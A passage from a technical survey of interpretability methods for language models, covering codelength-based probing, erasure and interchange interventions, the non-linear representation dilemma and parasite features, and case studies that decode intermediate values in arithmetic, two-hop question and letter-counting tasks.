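| All | 1,000 | | 592 | | 1,322 |

Both learners end at the same quality, so a researcher who tested only the final probes would see no difference. The slow learner's code is 730 bits longer because that learner was still close to guessing after 200 examples. The uniform code for all 1,000 values would take 3,322 bits.

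Voita and Titov estimate the probe's share of an online code by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the data. If that loss is 0.1 bits per value, the values account for 100 bits, which leaves 492 bits for the fast learner and 1,222 for the slow one. *Requential Coding* (2026) cautions that this kind of subtraction is not a rigorous measure of a model's size, since it doesn't correspond to a code that could transmit the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives it some theoretical support by proving that the difference is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights, measured relative to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce.

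### Part-of-speech tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with ELMo, including the control task, which assigns each distinct word a random tag. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Codelengths are in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Task | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part of speech | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
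| 0 | Control | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Part of speech | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Part of speech | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

Layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every sentence. That is enough to predict the control task's random labels, which are fixed for each word, but not to predict part of speech when it depends on context. Accuracy was therefore higher on the random labels than on the part-of-speech labels. But the variational code for the random labels was 64% longer, probably because the probe had to learn a separate label for each word, whereas words with the same part of speech tend to have similar vectors.

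At layer 1, the code for the control task was more than five times as long as the code for parts of speech. Training also kept more hidden units in the control probe, with 272 in one layer and 260 in the other, compared with 55 and 35 in the part-of-speech probe.

Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, using random weights lowered accuracy at layer 1 only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but it lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kilobits. Trained layers had shorter codes than random ones in almost every comparison across seven tasks. The exception was coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the variational code at layer 2 was 56.8 kilobits for the trained model and 54.3 for the random one. The online code was still shorter for the trained model, at 55 kilobits compared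 with 65, so the two codes can rank the same models differently.

### Stability across probe settings

Hewitt and Liang suggested choosing probe settings that give high selectivity. In a blog post, Voita (2020) objects that a probe tuned to do badly on one control task may not suit other tasks. She and Titov argue that codelength makes this tuning unnecessary.

They repeated the ELMo experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight were more accurate on the control task and two on the real one, but all ten had longer codes for the control task. The variational code for parts of speech stayed between 159 and 163 kilobits at layer 0, and between 82 and 85 at layer 1. Changing the random seed sometimes reversed the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but their codelengths stayed well apart.

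Codelengths for the control task were less stable. At layer 1, its online code ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, and the probes with the fewest units had the longest codes. The ranking of the two tasks was reliable, but the codelength of a hard task depended heavily on the probe. All ten probes were small neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show that linear or polynomial probes would give similar codelengths.

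### Reporting the whole trade-off

The variational code also depends on the prior. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out that a researcher can always choose a prior that gives a favored probe a short description. They propose reporting accuracy and complexity separately. A researcher trains many probes, plots the accuracy of each against its complexity, and keeps every probe that no other probe beats on both. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, summarizes the result.

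For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For multilayer probes, they shuffled the labels and measured how well the probe could memorize them.

They show that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal by itself. The theorem about mutual information had already undermined accuracy as a goal, and simplicity alone gives absurd rankings. On part-of-speech labels in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes of every complexity did better on one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, than on BERT's activations. The word alone is often enough to predict the label, and in English a lookup table of the training labels was right 86% of the time.

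Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend harder tasks, such as reconstructing a sentence's whole syntax tree. In English, the hypervolume on this task was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT led in four of the five languages they tested. The exception was Marathi, where fastText scored 0.27 and BERT 0.25.

The frontier shows how complex a decoder has to be to recover an intermediate value. In the two-bit example, a linear probe recovers the product from state 2, but a probe on state 1 needs a hidden layer. But the ability to memorize shuffled labels is a poor measure of complexity here, because a decoder may need very little memory to do arithmetic. A linear regression probe that adds two numbers would appear at the simple end of the frontier with high accuracy, even if the model had never computed the sum.

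### Dependence on dataset size

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that codelength depends on how many examples the researcher has. If Alice sends 9,000 more values in the worked example, at 0.1 bits each, the codes grow to 1,492 and 2,222 bits. The slow learner's code is then 1.5 times as long as the fast learner's, down from 2.2 times. With a million values, the codes would differ by less than 1%.

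More data can also reverse a ranking. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with parity, where the label records whether a fixed, unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose the input has 20 bits, and consider two activations:

- One holds the label itself but flips it 10% of the time. Each label costs 0.47 bits, however many examples there are.
- The other holds only the 20 input bits. A decoder that solves linear equations needs 1 bit for each example that it can't yet predict, which comes to 20 bits in total, and then predicts every label perfectly.

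If we ignore the bits needed to learn the error rate, the noisy label gives a shorter code than the raw input for up to 42 examples, and a longer one after that. A researcher with more than 42 examples would therefore rank an activation that holds only the inputs above one that holds the value with some noise. The result also depends on the decoder, since a neural network trained by gradient descent would probably need far more examples to learn parity.

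The same problem occurred with real data. With 461 part-of-speech tagging examples, the code for ELMo's layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1, but with 474,838 examples, layer 1's code was 43% shorter.

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε in advance and measuring the cost of reaching it. Let L(i) be the expected loss on new examples after training on i examples. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above the target:

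SDL = Σ_(i≥1) max(0, L(i) − ε)

In the worked example, with a target loss of 0.1 bits, the result is 492 bits for the fast learner and 1,222 bits for the slow one, regardless of how many values Alice sends afterwards. A simpler alternative is ε sample complexity, the smallest number of examples needed to reduce the loss to ε.

If no probe reaches the target, both measures give only a lower bound, which indicates that more data is needed. This happened for every ELMo layer when the dataset had 461 examples. With the full dataset and a target of 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples, layer 2 needed all 474,838, and layer 0 did not reach the target.

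The result still depends on the target. In the parity example, a target of 0.5 bits favors the noisy label, but only the raw input can meet a target of 0.4 bits. The result also depends on the probe and how the researcher trains it. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) reduces the dependence on a single probe by using a code that can switch between several probes as the data accumulate. For instance, a linear probe could encode the early examples and a deeper one the later examples.

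### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to use the online code. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender information in language models. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) use it to evaluate explanations of a model's behavior.

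*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength, so that datasets of different sizes are easier to compare. But the resulting compression score still depends on dataset size. In the worked example, the fast learner scores 5.6 with 1,000 values and 22 with 10,000.

In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) used the online code to test whether the activations of a time-series forecasting model encode the frequency of a wave. As a control, they replaced the true labels with random ones and expected that a good probe would not compress the random labels. But if each example gets its own random label, this control can't measure how much a probe memorizes.

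Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the same ideas to fine-tuning. They want to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. This resembles the question of whether a probe reads a value or learns to compute it. Their measure subtracts the final model's loss on test data:

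EDL = L_online − n × (final test loss per example)

Unlike surplus description length, it doesn't require the researcher to choose a target or know the best possible loss. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is zero when each example's label is random. They also emphasize that it depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons should keep the algorithm fixed.

Studies of intermediate values report accuracy more often than codelength. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of reasoning that models don't write out, presents probe accuracy as the way to measure whether hidden states encode intermediate results. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, a logistic probe and a multilayer probe both predicted the model's results for the steps of written solutions with about 92% accuracy. Codelengths could show whether one probe needed many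 more examples than the other to reach that accuracy.

### Hard functions and easy functions

A short code is good evidence that an activation holds an intermediate value if the value would be hard for the probe to compute from the inputs. For example, suppose the value is (a + b) mod 7, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 6. Suppose also that the probe can't do arithmetic but can recognize any pattern in an activation and remember its label after seeing it once. Encoding the label then takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits for each new pattern and no bits for repeated patterns.

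If the activation holds only a and b, the probe has to learn all 49 pairs, and the total code length is 138 bits. The total falls to 20 bits if the activation holds only the remainder, because the probe then has to learn at most seven patterns. Both probes eventually reach 100% accuracy, but the first code is about seven times as long.

A real probe might learn modular addition from a few examples. For instance, if the activation encodes a and b as points on circles, a probe that multiplies coordinates could find the rule this quickly. The codelength for the matched function, (a − b) mod 7, can help detect such cases.

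Codelength is more useful than accuracy in this comparison because it can differ between two probes that both score perfectly. If the activation holds a, b and the remainder of their sum, the probe can read that remainder directly but has to compute the remainder of the difference, which should take more examples. A much shorter code for the sum would therefore be evidence that the model had computed it. The comparison needs an untrained network as a control, because random layers might also make the sum easier to learn.

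A long code is weaker evidence that the value is absent, because the code is long whether the product is scrambled (state 3) or was never computed (state 1).

If a model encodes two numbers a and b linearly, a short code for a + b is very weak evidence that the model stores the sum. A linear probe needs one weight vector whether it reads a stored sum or adds a and b itself, and neither vector is necessarily harder to learn or takes more bits to send.

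Codelength also omits anything the decoder knows before it sees the first label. In the online code, Alice and Bob both have the starting weights already, so the codelength doesn't include the bits needed to send them. That is reasonable for a small probe with random weights, but an Activation Oracle that can already add might need very few labels to report 7 from an activation that holds only 3 and 4.

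## Whether interventions settle the question

A decoder works only on the activation, so its score would stay the same if we cut every connection from that activation to the rest of the model. Decoding scores such as accuracy, V-information and codelength therefore cannot show that the model uses a value. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and observe the output. They can erase the value and check whether the model gets worse, or replace it with the value from another prompt and check whether the answer changes to match.

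### Erasing the value

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed the erasure test in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, passed what remained to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. The test assumes that removing information a model uses will change its behavior. They found that high probing accuracy for a property does not mean the model uses it to predict words.

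To erase a value, a researcher can fit a linear probe with weight vector w and remove the part of the activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The researcher then fits a new probe to h′ and repeats the step until no linear probe does better than guessing. This procedure removes only what a linear probe can read. In state 3 of the two-bit example, a linear probe can't read the scrambled product, so the procedure would leave it in place and the model could go on using it.

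Erasure can also give a false positive. Suppose an activation holds a = 3 and b = 4 separately, and later layers compute (a + b) × 5 by multiplying first, as 3 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 35. A linear probe for the sum has weights w = (1, 1). Erasing that direction turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5), so the later layers output −2.5 + 2.5 = 0 instead of 35, even though the model never added 3 and 4.

Removing any direction can do some damage, so the drop in accuracy needs a baseline. Erasing the same number of random directions provides one.

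### Swapping the value between prompts

An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction. Take (3 + 4) × 5 as the base prompt and (2 + 7) × 6 as the source prompt:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds the sum, 9.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and put the recorded part in place of the part that supposedly holds 7.
3. Let the model finish, and read its answer.

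If the model uses the sum from that location, it should now answer 9 × 5 = 45. Other answers would suggest that the swapped part carries something else:

| What the swapped part carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 35 |
| a + b | 9 × 5 = 45 |
| a | (2 + 4) × 5 = 30 |
| b | (3 + 7) × 5 = 50 |
| c | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| ac | 12 + 20 = 32 |
| bc | 15 + 42 = 57 |
| The final answer | 54 |

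The two prompts must differ in c, because if c were 5 in both, swapping the sum and swapping the final answer would both give 45. Researchers summarize the results as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer. Gurnee and colleagues followed the same logic when they swapped spider and ant along Jacobian lens directions.

An answer of 45 does not show that the model had already added the numbers. Suppose again that the activation holds (3, 4) and that later layers multiply each number by 5 before adding. Replacing the part along (1, 1) with the corresponding part of (2, 7) gives (4, 5), and the later layers output 20 + 25 = 45. The swap works because the correct answer depends on a and b only through their sum, whichever way the model computes it.

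### The map that locates the value

Swapping a whole activation is simple, but it moves everything at that location. To swap only the sum, a researcher needs a map φ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, some of which hold the sum. If those are the first k coordinates, the new activation is

h_new = φ⁻¹(first k coordinates of φ(h_source), the rest of φ(h_base))

The map has to be invertible so that the result can go back into the model. In distributed alignment search, researchers freeze the model and train φ so that the model's answers after each swap match those of a hypothesized algorithm. This method belongs to the causal abstraction framework, under which a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

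As with a probe, the researcher trains the map on the results that the hypothesized algorithm should give, so an expressive map may learn to produce those results itself.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem has no limit if φ can be any invertible function. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some φ makes every swap between real inputs give the algorithm's answer. The conditions are:

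- The possible inputs are countable, as text prompts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable, although the second and third can fail for some networks. The second is also what makes every intermediate value recoverable.

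The proof constructs a φ in which each coordinate on its own identifies the whole prompt. This is possible because a single real number can encode countably many labels. In the example, the swapped coordinate identifies (2 + 7) × 6 and the remaining coordinates identify (3 + 4) × 5. No real prompt produces this mixture, so the proof can define φ⁻¹ to map it to an activation from which the network outputs 45. The map therefore computes the answer from the two prompts, and the network only outputs it.

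Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could train it on limited data. They therefore tested how well maps of different expressivity performed in practice.

### What trained maps achieved

The experiments compared three kinds of map. Identity maps swap individual numbers in the activation. Linear maps first rotate or reflect the activation, so the swap can follow any direction. Nonlinear maps are invertible neural networks, which become more expressive with more layers or hidden units.

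The first task was to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), where each x is a list of four numbers. A small three-layer network solved it with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the intermediate equalities were much harder to swap in the third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, the swaps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so the apparent location of the values depended on the map. The most expressive maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

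The second task was indirect-object identification, in which the model must name the person who receives something. The hypothesized intermediate value was whether the giver was the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on all four models even before training. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

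On the largest model, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every training checkpoint. Linear maps came close to perfect only at the end of training, and their accuracy followed the model's ability much more closely. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that linear maps may also learn part of the task.

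A third experiment comes closest to the question of whether a model adds first or multiplies first. Let p, q and r each record whether two lists of numbers match. A network can compute "(p and q) or (q and r)" directly, or as "q and (p or r)", which always gives the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate values of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to hold those of the second. They then looked for both algorithms in both networks:

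| Algorithm the network learned | Linear map, correct algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference between the two |
| q and (p or r) | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% for both |

Here the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. The linear map identified it and the nonlinear map did not.

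Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss values that the model encodes in other ways, but one who allows any map can find any algorithm. Researchers have no agreed way to choose a point in between. Many of them adopted interventions to avoid the debate over how expressive a probe should be, and the same debate now applies to the maps used in interventions.

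### Restricting the map

How much a linear restriction would miss depends on how often models encode variables nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. The clear cases came from small networks, such as recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Days of the week arranged on a circle still count as linearly encoded, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can swap both coordinates of that plane together. However, researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, so the lack of known cases in large language models is only moderate evidence that nonlinear encoding is rare in them.

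Another option is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. The main language-model experiments used new test sentences, but the names in them also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with names that weren't in the training data, nonlinear maps no longer worked when the model had random weights. On the trained model, they still worked perfectly, and linear maps did reasonably well. Like held-out pairs for probes, this test can't rule out a map that has learned a general rule.

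A map can also fail because it is not expressive enough or because its training went badly. In the equality task, no map could swap the identity of x₁ with better than about 50% accuracy, although further tests suggested that the activations did encode it. In one of five runs of the name experiment, the map failed on a model that had learned the task.

### Dormant pathways

Even a linear map can make a swap succeed when the model doesn't use the value. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, (k, t), during two-digit addition. The number k is +1 if the units digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but no later layer uses it. The number t is 0 on every ordinary prompt, and later layers add 10t to the answer.

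The base prompt, 27 + 64 = 91, has a carry, and the source prompt, 18 + 11 = 29, does not. Removing the carry from the base should change its answer from 91 to 81. Replacing the base activation's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the source's component changes the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the model outputs 81. When the two prompts are reversed, the answer rises from 29 to 39, also as predicted. Every swap succeeds, although the model never reads k and ordinarily never uses t.

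Makelov and colleagues described such illusions in 2024, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Parasite Features*. Wu and colleagues replied that a swap can be faithful even if it also changes something that doesn't affect later layers. For example, if t were +1 with a carry and −1 without one, the diagonal would be a real code for the carry, even though the model uses only half of it. A swap's faithfulness depends on whether the part the model uses varies with the value on ordinary prompts.

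Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond dormant directions. A linear map can join any direction that separates prompts by a value to any direction that changes the output, if the groups of prompts are far enough apart along the first direction and the prompts within each group are close enough together. They call this combination a parasite feature. They also prove a version of the theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

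The first test, on Pythia-1B, used a deliberately absurd algorithm in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject takes a plural one. In real English, "the woman next to the counter" takes "is", so English text would not teach the model to use gender this way. Even so, swaps found with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates strongly affected the verb. Swaps found with rotations alone had a weaker effect.

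They then looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more expressive map succeeded. Two checks indicated that the success was spurious:

- Prompts with and without a carry lay apart in one direction, while the answer changed by 10 in a perpendicular direction. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, by contrast, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
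- Erasing both coordinates lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.

The same kind of map could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10. No sensible addition algorithm does this, so testing other amounts works like a control task for interventions. If a map can make the carry change the answer by 20 as easily as by 10, a successful swap at 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses the carry.

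Spurious swaps often produce activations that no prompt would, such as (0, −1) in the example. Comparing altered activations with ordinary ones can reveal some of these swaps, but not all. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that a parasite feature may change an activation into one that the model produces on other inputs.

### When a used value survives the intervention

An intervention can also fail because the model has stored the value more than once. Suppose two parts of the activation both hold the sum 7, and the next layer averages them before multiplying by 5. Replacing one copy with 9 gives an average of 8 and an answer of 40. If only 45 counts as a success, the intervention is scored as a failure, although the model uses both copies. If a later layer instead uses the second copy only when the first is missing, erasing the first does not change the answer.

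The prompt is another backup, because in a transformer 3 and 4 remain available at their own token positions. A later layer may be able to add them again after a researcher has erased the sum elsewhere. Other researchers have found that language models can compensate for removed parts, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat their erasure result as strong evidence but not proof.

Intervening on all suspected copies together can reduce this problem. Recording how the probabilities of 35 and 45 change also helps, because a partial effect may shift them without changing the top answer.

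### Which results justify "used"

Decoding and the two interventions have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is much stronger evidence than a high score on any one.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A decoder recovers the value, but neither swapping nor erasing it affects the output | The value is accessible; the model may ignore it or have a backup |
| Erasing the value does more damage than erasing random directions | The model uses something in the erased part, possibly only the inputs |
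| Swaps give the predicted answers, but erasure has no effect | Either a spurious pathway or a backup copy |
| Only a flexible nonlinear map makes the swaps succeed | Very little, unless the same kind of map fails on an untrained network and for rival algorithms |
| Linear swaps succeed on new numbers, erasure does damage, and the same kind of map fails for rival algorithms | The model uses the value |

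For the last result, moving the activation along the direction a probe reads should also change the output. In the carry example, moving the activation from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) changes the probe's reading but leaves the answer at 91, which shows that the pathway is spurious.

Swaps also succeed when the model holds a and b separately, so a test for a sum also needs to probe for a and b at the same location. If the probes recover a + b well but a and b poorly, and swapping the sum gives 45, the model has probably added the numbers by that point and used the result.

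## Different decoders on the same reasoning problems

Researchers who look for intermediate values in multi-step problems usually run one or two decoders and sometimes an intervention. Recent studies of addition, modular arithmetic, two-step factual questions and letter counting show how much whether a value counts as present depends on which decoder researchers use and where they apply it.

### Addition over filler tokens

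Some models answer more questions correctly when the prompt has meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for intermediate values at these filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two atomic numbers, as in "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Here the intermediate values are 74 and 6, and the answer is 80. Adding fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and adding the numbers 1 to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%.

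Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 at every layer and filler position, with ten dots as filler, and recorded how often the top-ranked number was the first addend, the second addend or the sum. When the model answered correctly, the first addend appeared at the first few filler positions, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both addends still appeared but the sum did not. They conclude that in these cases the model had retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

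The missing sum is weaker evidence than the two addends. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so the correct sum can't rank first at the answer position when the model is about to answer wrongly. The model might also have added the numbers incorrectly, or stored the sum in a form the lens doesn't decode. Looking for the model's wrong answer at the same layers and positions would help identify incorrect additions. A linear probe for the sum would help less, because it could compute the sum from the addends itself.

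A Jacobian lens gave its strongest readings at the same layer and position as the logit lens for all three values, and its accuracy was within two percentage points of the logit lens's. This makes it less likely that drifting coordinates distorted the readout. But both lenses use the same output matrix and read only single tokens, so they could miss the same intermediate values.

To test whether the model used these values, the researchers replaced what later tokens could read from the filler positions with the corresponding material from another prompt. They used 405 pairs of 50-dot prompts with the same second element but different first elements. Replacing the material at all 53 filler positions raised the other prompt's answer 70 places from rank 88. Replacing only the 12 positions where the lens often found the first addend raised it 65 places, and replacing only the other 41 raised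 it 12 places.

The lens therefore did well at locating the positions that mattered. But even with all the positions replaced, the model gave the other prompt's answer in only 7.4% of pairs. The test also can't distinguish the number 74 from the name tungsten, because each determines the other.

The same ambiguity affects the last decoder in the study, a language model that guessed the numbers involved in each prompt from 50 high-scoring lens tokens. On DeepSeek V3, the two addends were the two highest-scoring numbers in 35.2% of correctly answered prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given all 50 tokens, its top two guesses were the two addends in 82.3%. Its success rate fell to 36.4% when the researchers removed all non-number tokens, because the removed words often included element names.

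Brauer and colleagues conclude that Sonnet selects from the numbers in the list. But when they kept the words and replaced both addends with random numbers, Sonnet still succeeded in 39.2% of cases, probably by working out many of the atomic numbers from the names. Giving Sonnet the list from a different prompt reduced its success to almost zero, which rules out lucky guesses but not inference from the names. Another task used made-up variable names and random numbers, so Sonnet could not infer the intermediate value from the words. It recovered the value in 82.6% of cases, compared with 82.1% for the top two numbers alone.

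### Polynomials in latent positions

In Liang and Pan's task, each step multiplies the previous value by the next input and adds 1, modulo 50. On two-step problems, the linear probe and the logit lens both detected the intermediate value s₂ at all six latent positions. The probe's confidence was close to 1, while the lens's probabilities were lower. The lens's probabilities are averages over all the layers, which may explain much of the difference.

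The probe found no sign of the last input, x₃, at the latent positions, but gave it a probability of about 0.85 at the answer position. Interventions were consistent with this. When Liang and Pan corrupted x₃ in the prompt and then restored the correct activations at the latent positions, no answers recovered. Restoring the activation at the answer position after the second of the three layers recovered every answer. The model therefore computes s₂ in the latent positions and combines it with x₃ at the answer position.

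When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to any of the latent positions or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Unblocking any one of the first four latent positions recovered most of the accuracy. The third and fourth positions therefore hold a usable s₂, although restoring one position at a time had suggested that the model used s₂ only early in the latent sequence. Restoring the third or fourth position had no effect, probably because the answer position could still read a wrong s₂ from the other positions, which outweighed the correct one.

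On problems with four or more steps, both decoders found only the last one or two intermediate values. The model may not need the exact earlier values, because multiplication modulo 50 can give the same result for different inputs. If the next input is 10, for example, s = 3 and s = 8 both lead to 31. With a prime modulus and a nonzero input, different values of s always lead to different results. When Liang and Pan used prime moduli, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became harder to decode or disappeared.

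The model may also have computed different intermediate values. Since s₄ = s₂x₃x₄ + x₄ + 1, it could multiply x₃ by x₄ and reach s₄ without computing s₃. When the researchers corrupted the earlier inputs, restoring activations at the latent positions recovered some answers, so information about those inputs did pass through these positions. A probe for x₃x₄ would test whether the model used this method.

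### Bridge entities in two-hop questions

To answer "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", a model can first identify Justin Bieber, the bridge entity. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared the bridge entities in models' written reasoning with those that linear probes found in the models' activations. They trained the probes on single-hop questions to predict the first token of the answer from the activation at the last token of the subject, such as Hailey Bieber. They then applied the probes to two-hop questions, both at that token and where the name appeared again in the first step of the written reasoning, and counted the bridge entity as found if a probe detected it at either position.

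In 32.0% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 42.9% for Qwen3 8B and 54.3% for Gemma 2 9B, the written reasoning named a bridge entity that the probes had not found. Hong and colleagues say this suggests that the models reach the answer through a shortcut.

The probes can't establish that, because they were applied at only two positions. If a model writes "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber", it has to predict "Justin" at the token "is", so the last activation at that token must encode the start of the bridge entity. A negative result at "Hailey Bieber" may just mean that the model identified the spouse slightly later. The probes' held-out accuracy was between 0.83 and 0.91 across the study's three tasks, so many of the misses are more likely due to the choice of position than to weak probes.

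Hong and colleagues also used the tuned lens. At "Hailey Bieber" in the question, this lens should rank a question mark highly because that is the next token, so a negative result from that position would be very weak evidence.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared lenses and positions on Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the bridge entity is the state, Texas, and the answer is Austin. The table gives the median layer at which the state first entered each lens's top five, for the 25 questions about US cities that the model answered correctly. The last column gives the share of 40 pairs in which swapping the state for another along Jacobian lens directions produced the new state's capital.

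| Position | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| City name | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 92% |
| Last token | Layer 23 | Layer 25 | 8% at most |

The swaps at the city name worked best at layer 21, where the logit lens typically did not yet show the state. This is strong evidence of a false negative, because the model was using a value that the lens ranked low. At the last token, both lenses showed the state, but swapping it rarely led to the new capital. On the Dallas question, the swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento".

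On questions about cities outside the US, the model used the country to find the capital. Swapping the country at the city name made it answer with the new country's capital in 98% of pairs. The order of the readouts misleadingly suggested a memorized direct link from city to capital, because in 77% of the questions the Jacobian lens showed the capital at the last token no later than the country.

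Zahedi and colleagues also tested the Jacobian lens on words that were certainly present, because they were in the prompt at the position being studied. For naming a country's capital, the lens ranked the country first or second at its own token from layer 1 onward. For giving an antonym or a French translation, it ranked the prompt word only about 200th at layer 4. Replacing the word's whole activation with that of a different word still changed the answer to match the new word in 80–88% of cases, so the activation held information about the word that the lens did not detect.

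The lens did worse on words with many meanings, possibly because it averages over contexts in which those words have different effects. Researchers can run this kind of check before interpreting a negative result, because a decoder that misses values known to be present gives little evidence that another value is absent.

### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to count letters, such as the number of i's in "distribution". They used 10,000 prompts in which the correct answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and some answered 1 almost every time.

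Linear probes did much better. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words it had not been trained on. At the last token of the word, average accuracy was above 80% at most layers in every model. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy dropped below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model must answer. They conclude that the models often compute the correct count internally but fail to express it.

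The probes show that information about spelling is accessible, but not that the models count letters. As the researchers point out, testing on new words rules out memorized counts, but a linear probe can still get the count by adding up separate signals for each occurrence of a letter. The models also have to identify which letter to count, whereas each probe is trained to count a particular one.

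The activation for "distribution" could therefore encode the whole spelling without giving the letter i any special status. Researchers could test this by probing for the number of t's on prompts that ask about i's. If that probe scored equally well, the high scores would reflect the model's knowledge of spelling rather than progress toward answering the question.

The probe scores are also hard to compare with the models' 33%, because the probes' data included words without the letter and the number of possible counts varied by letter. For a letter such as q, which rarely occurs twice in a word, the only options may be 0 and 1, so guessing would score 50%.

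Datta and colleagues also claim that late layers suppress the correct count. To test this, they applied the logit lens to prompts the model got wrong and measured the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the correct count. This gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer, 1, by about 30 percentage points.

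But a wrong answer always ends up with a higher probability than the correct one, so the gap must open at some layer. The late layers might suppress a correct count, or they might add a default answer when no count is available. The case for suppression would be stronger if the lens ranked the correct count first before the gap opened.

Activation patching provides some evidence of suppression. When the researchers copied the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from one prompt to another, the model's preference for the first prompt's correct count fell. This suggests that the head suppresses the correct count, but it doesn't show that an earlier layer had already computed that count.

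### When only Patchscopes finds the answer

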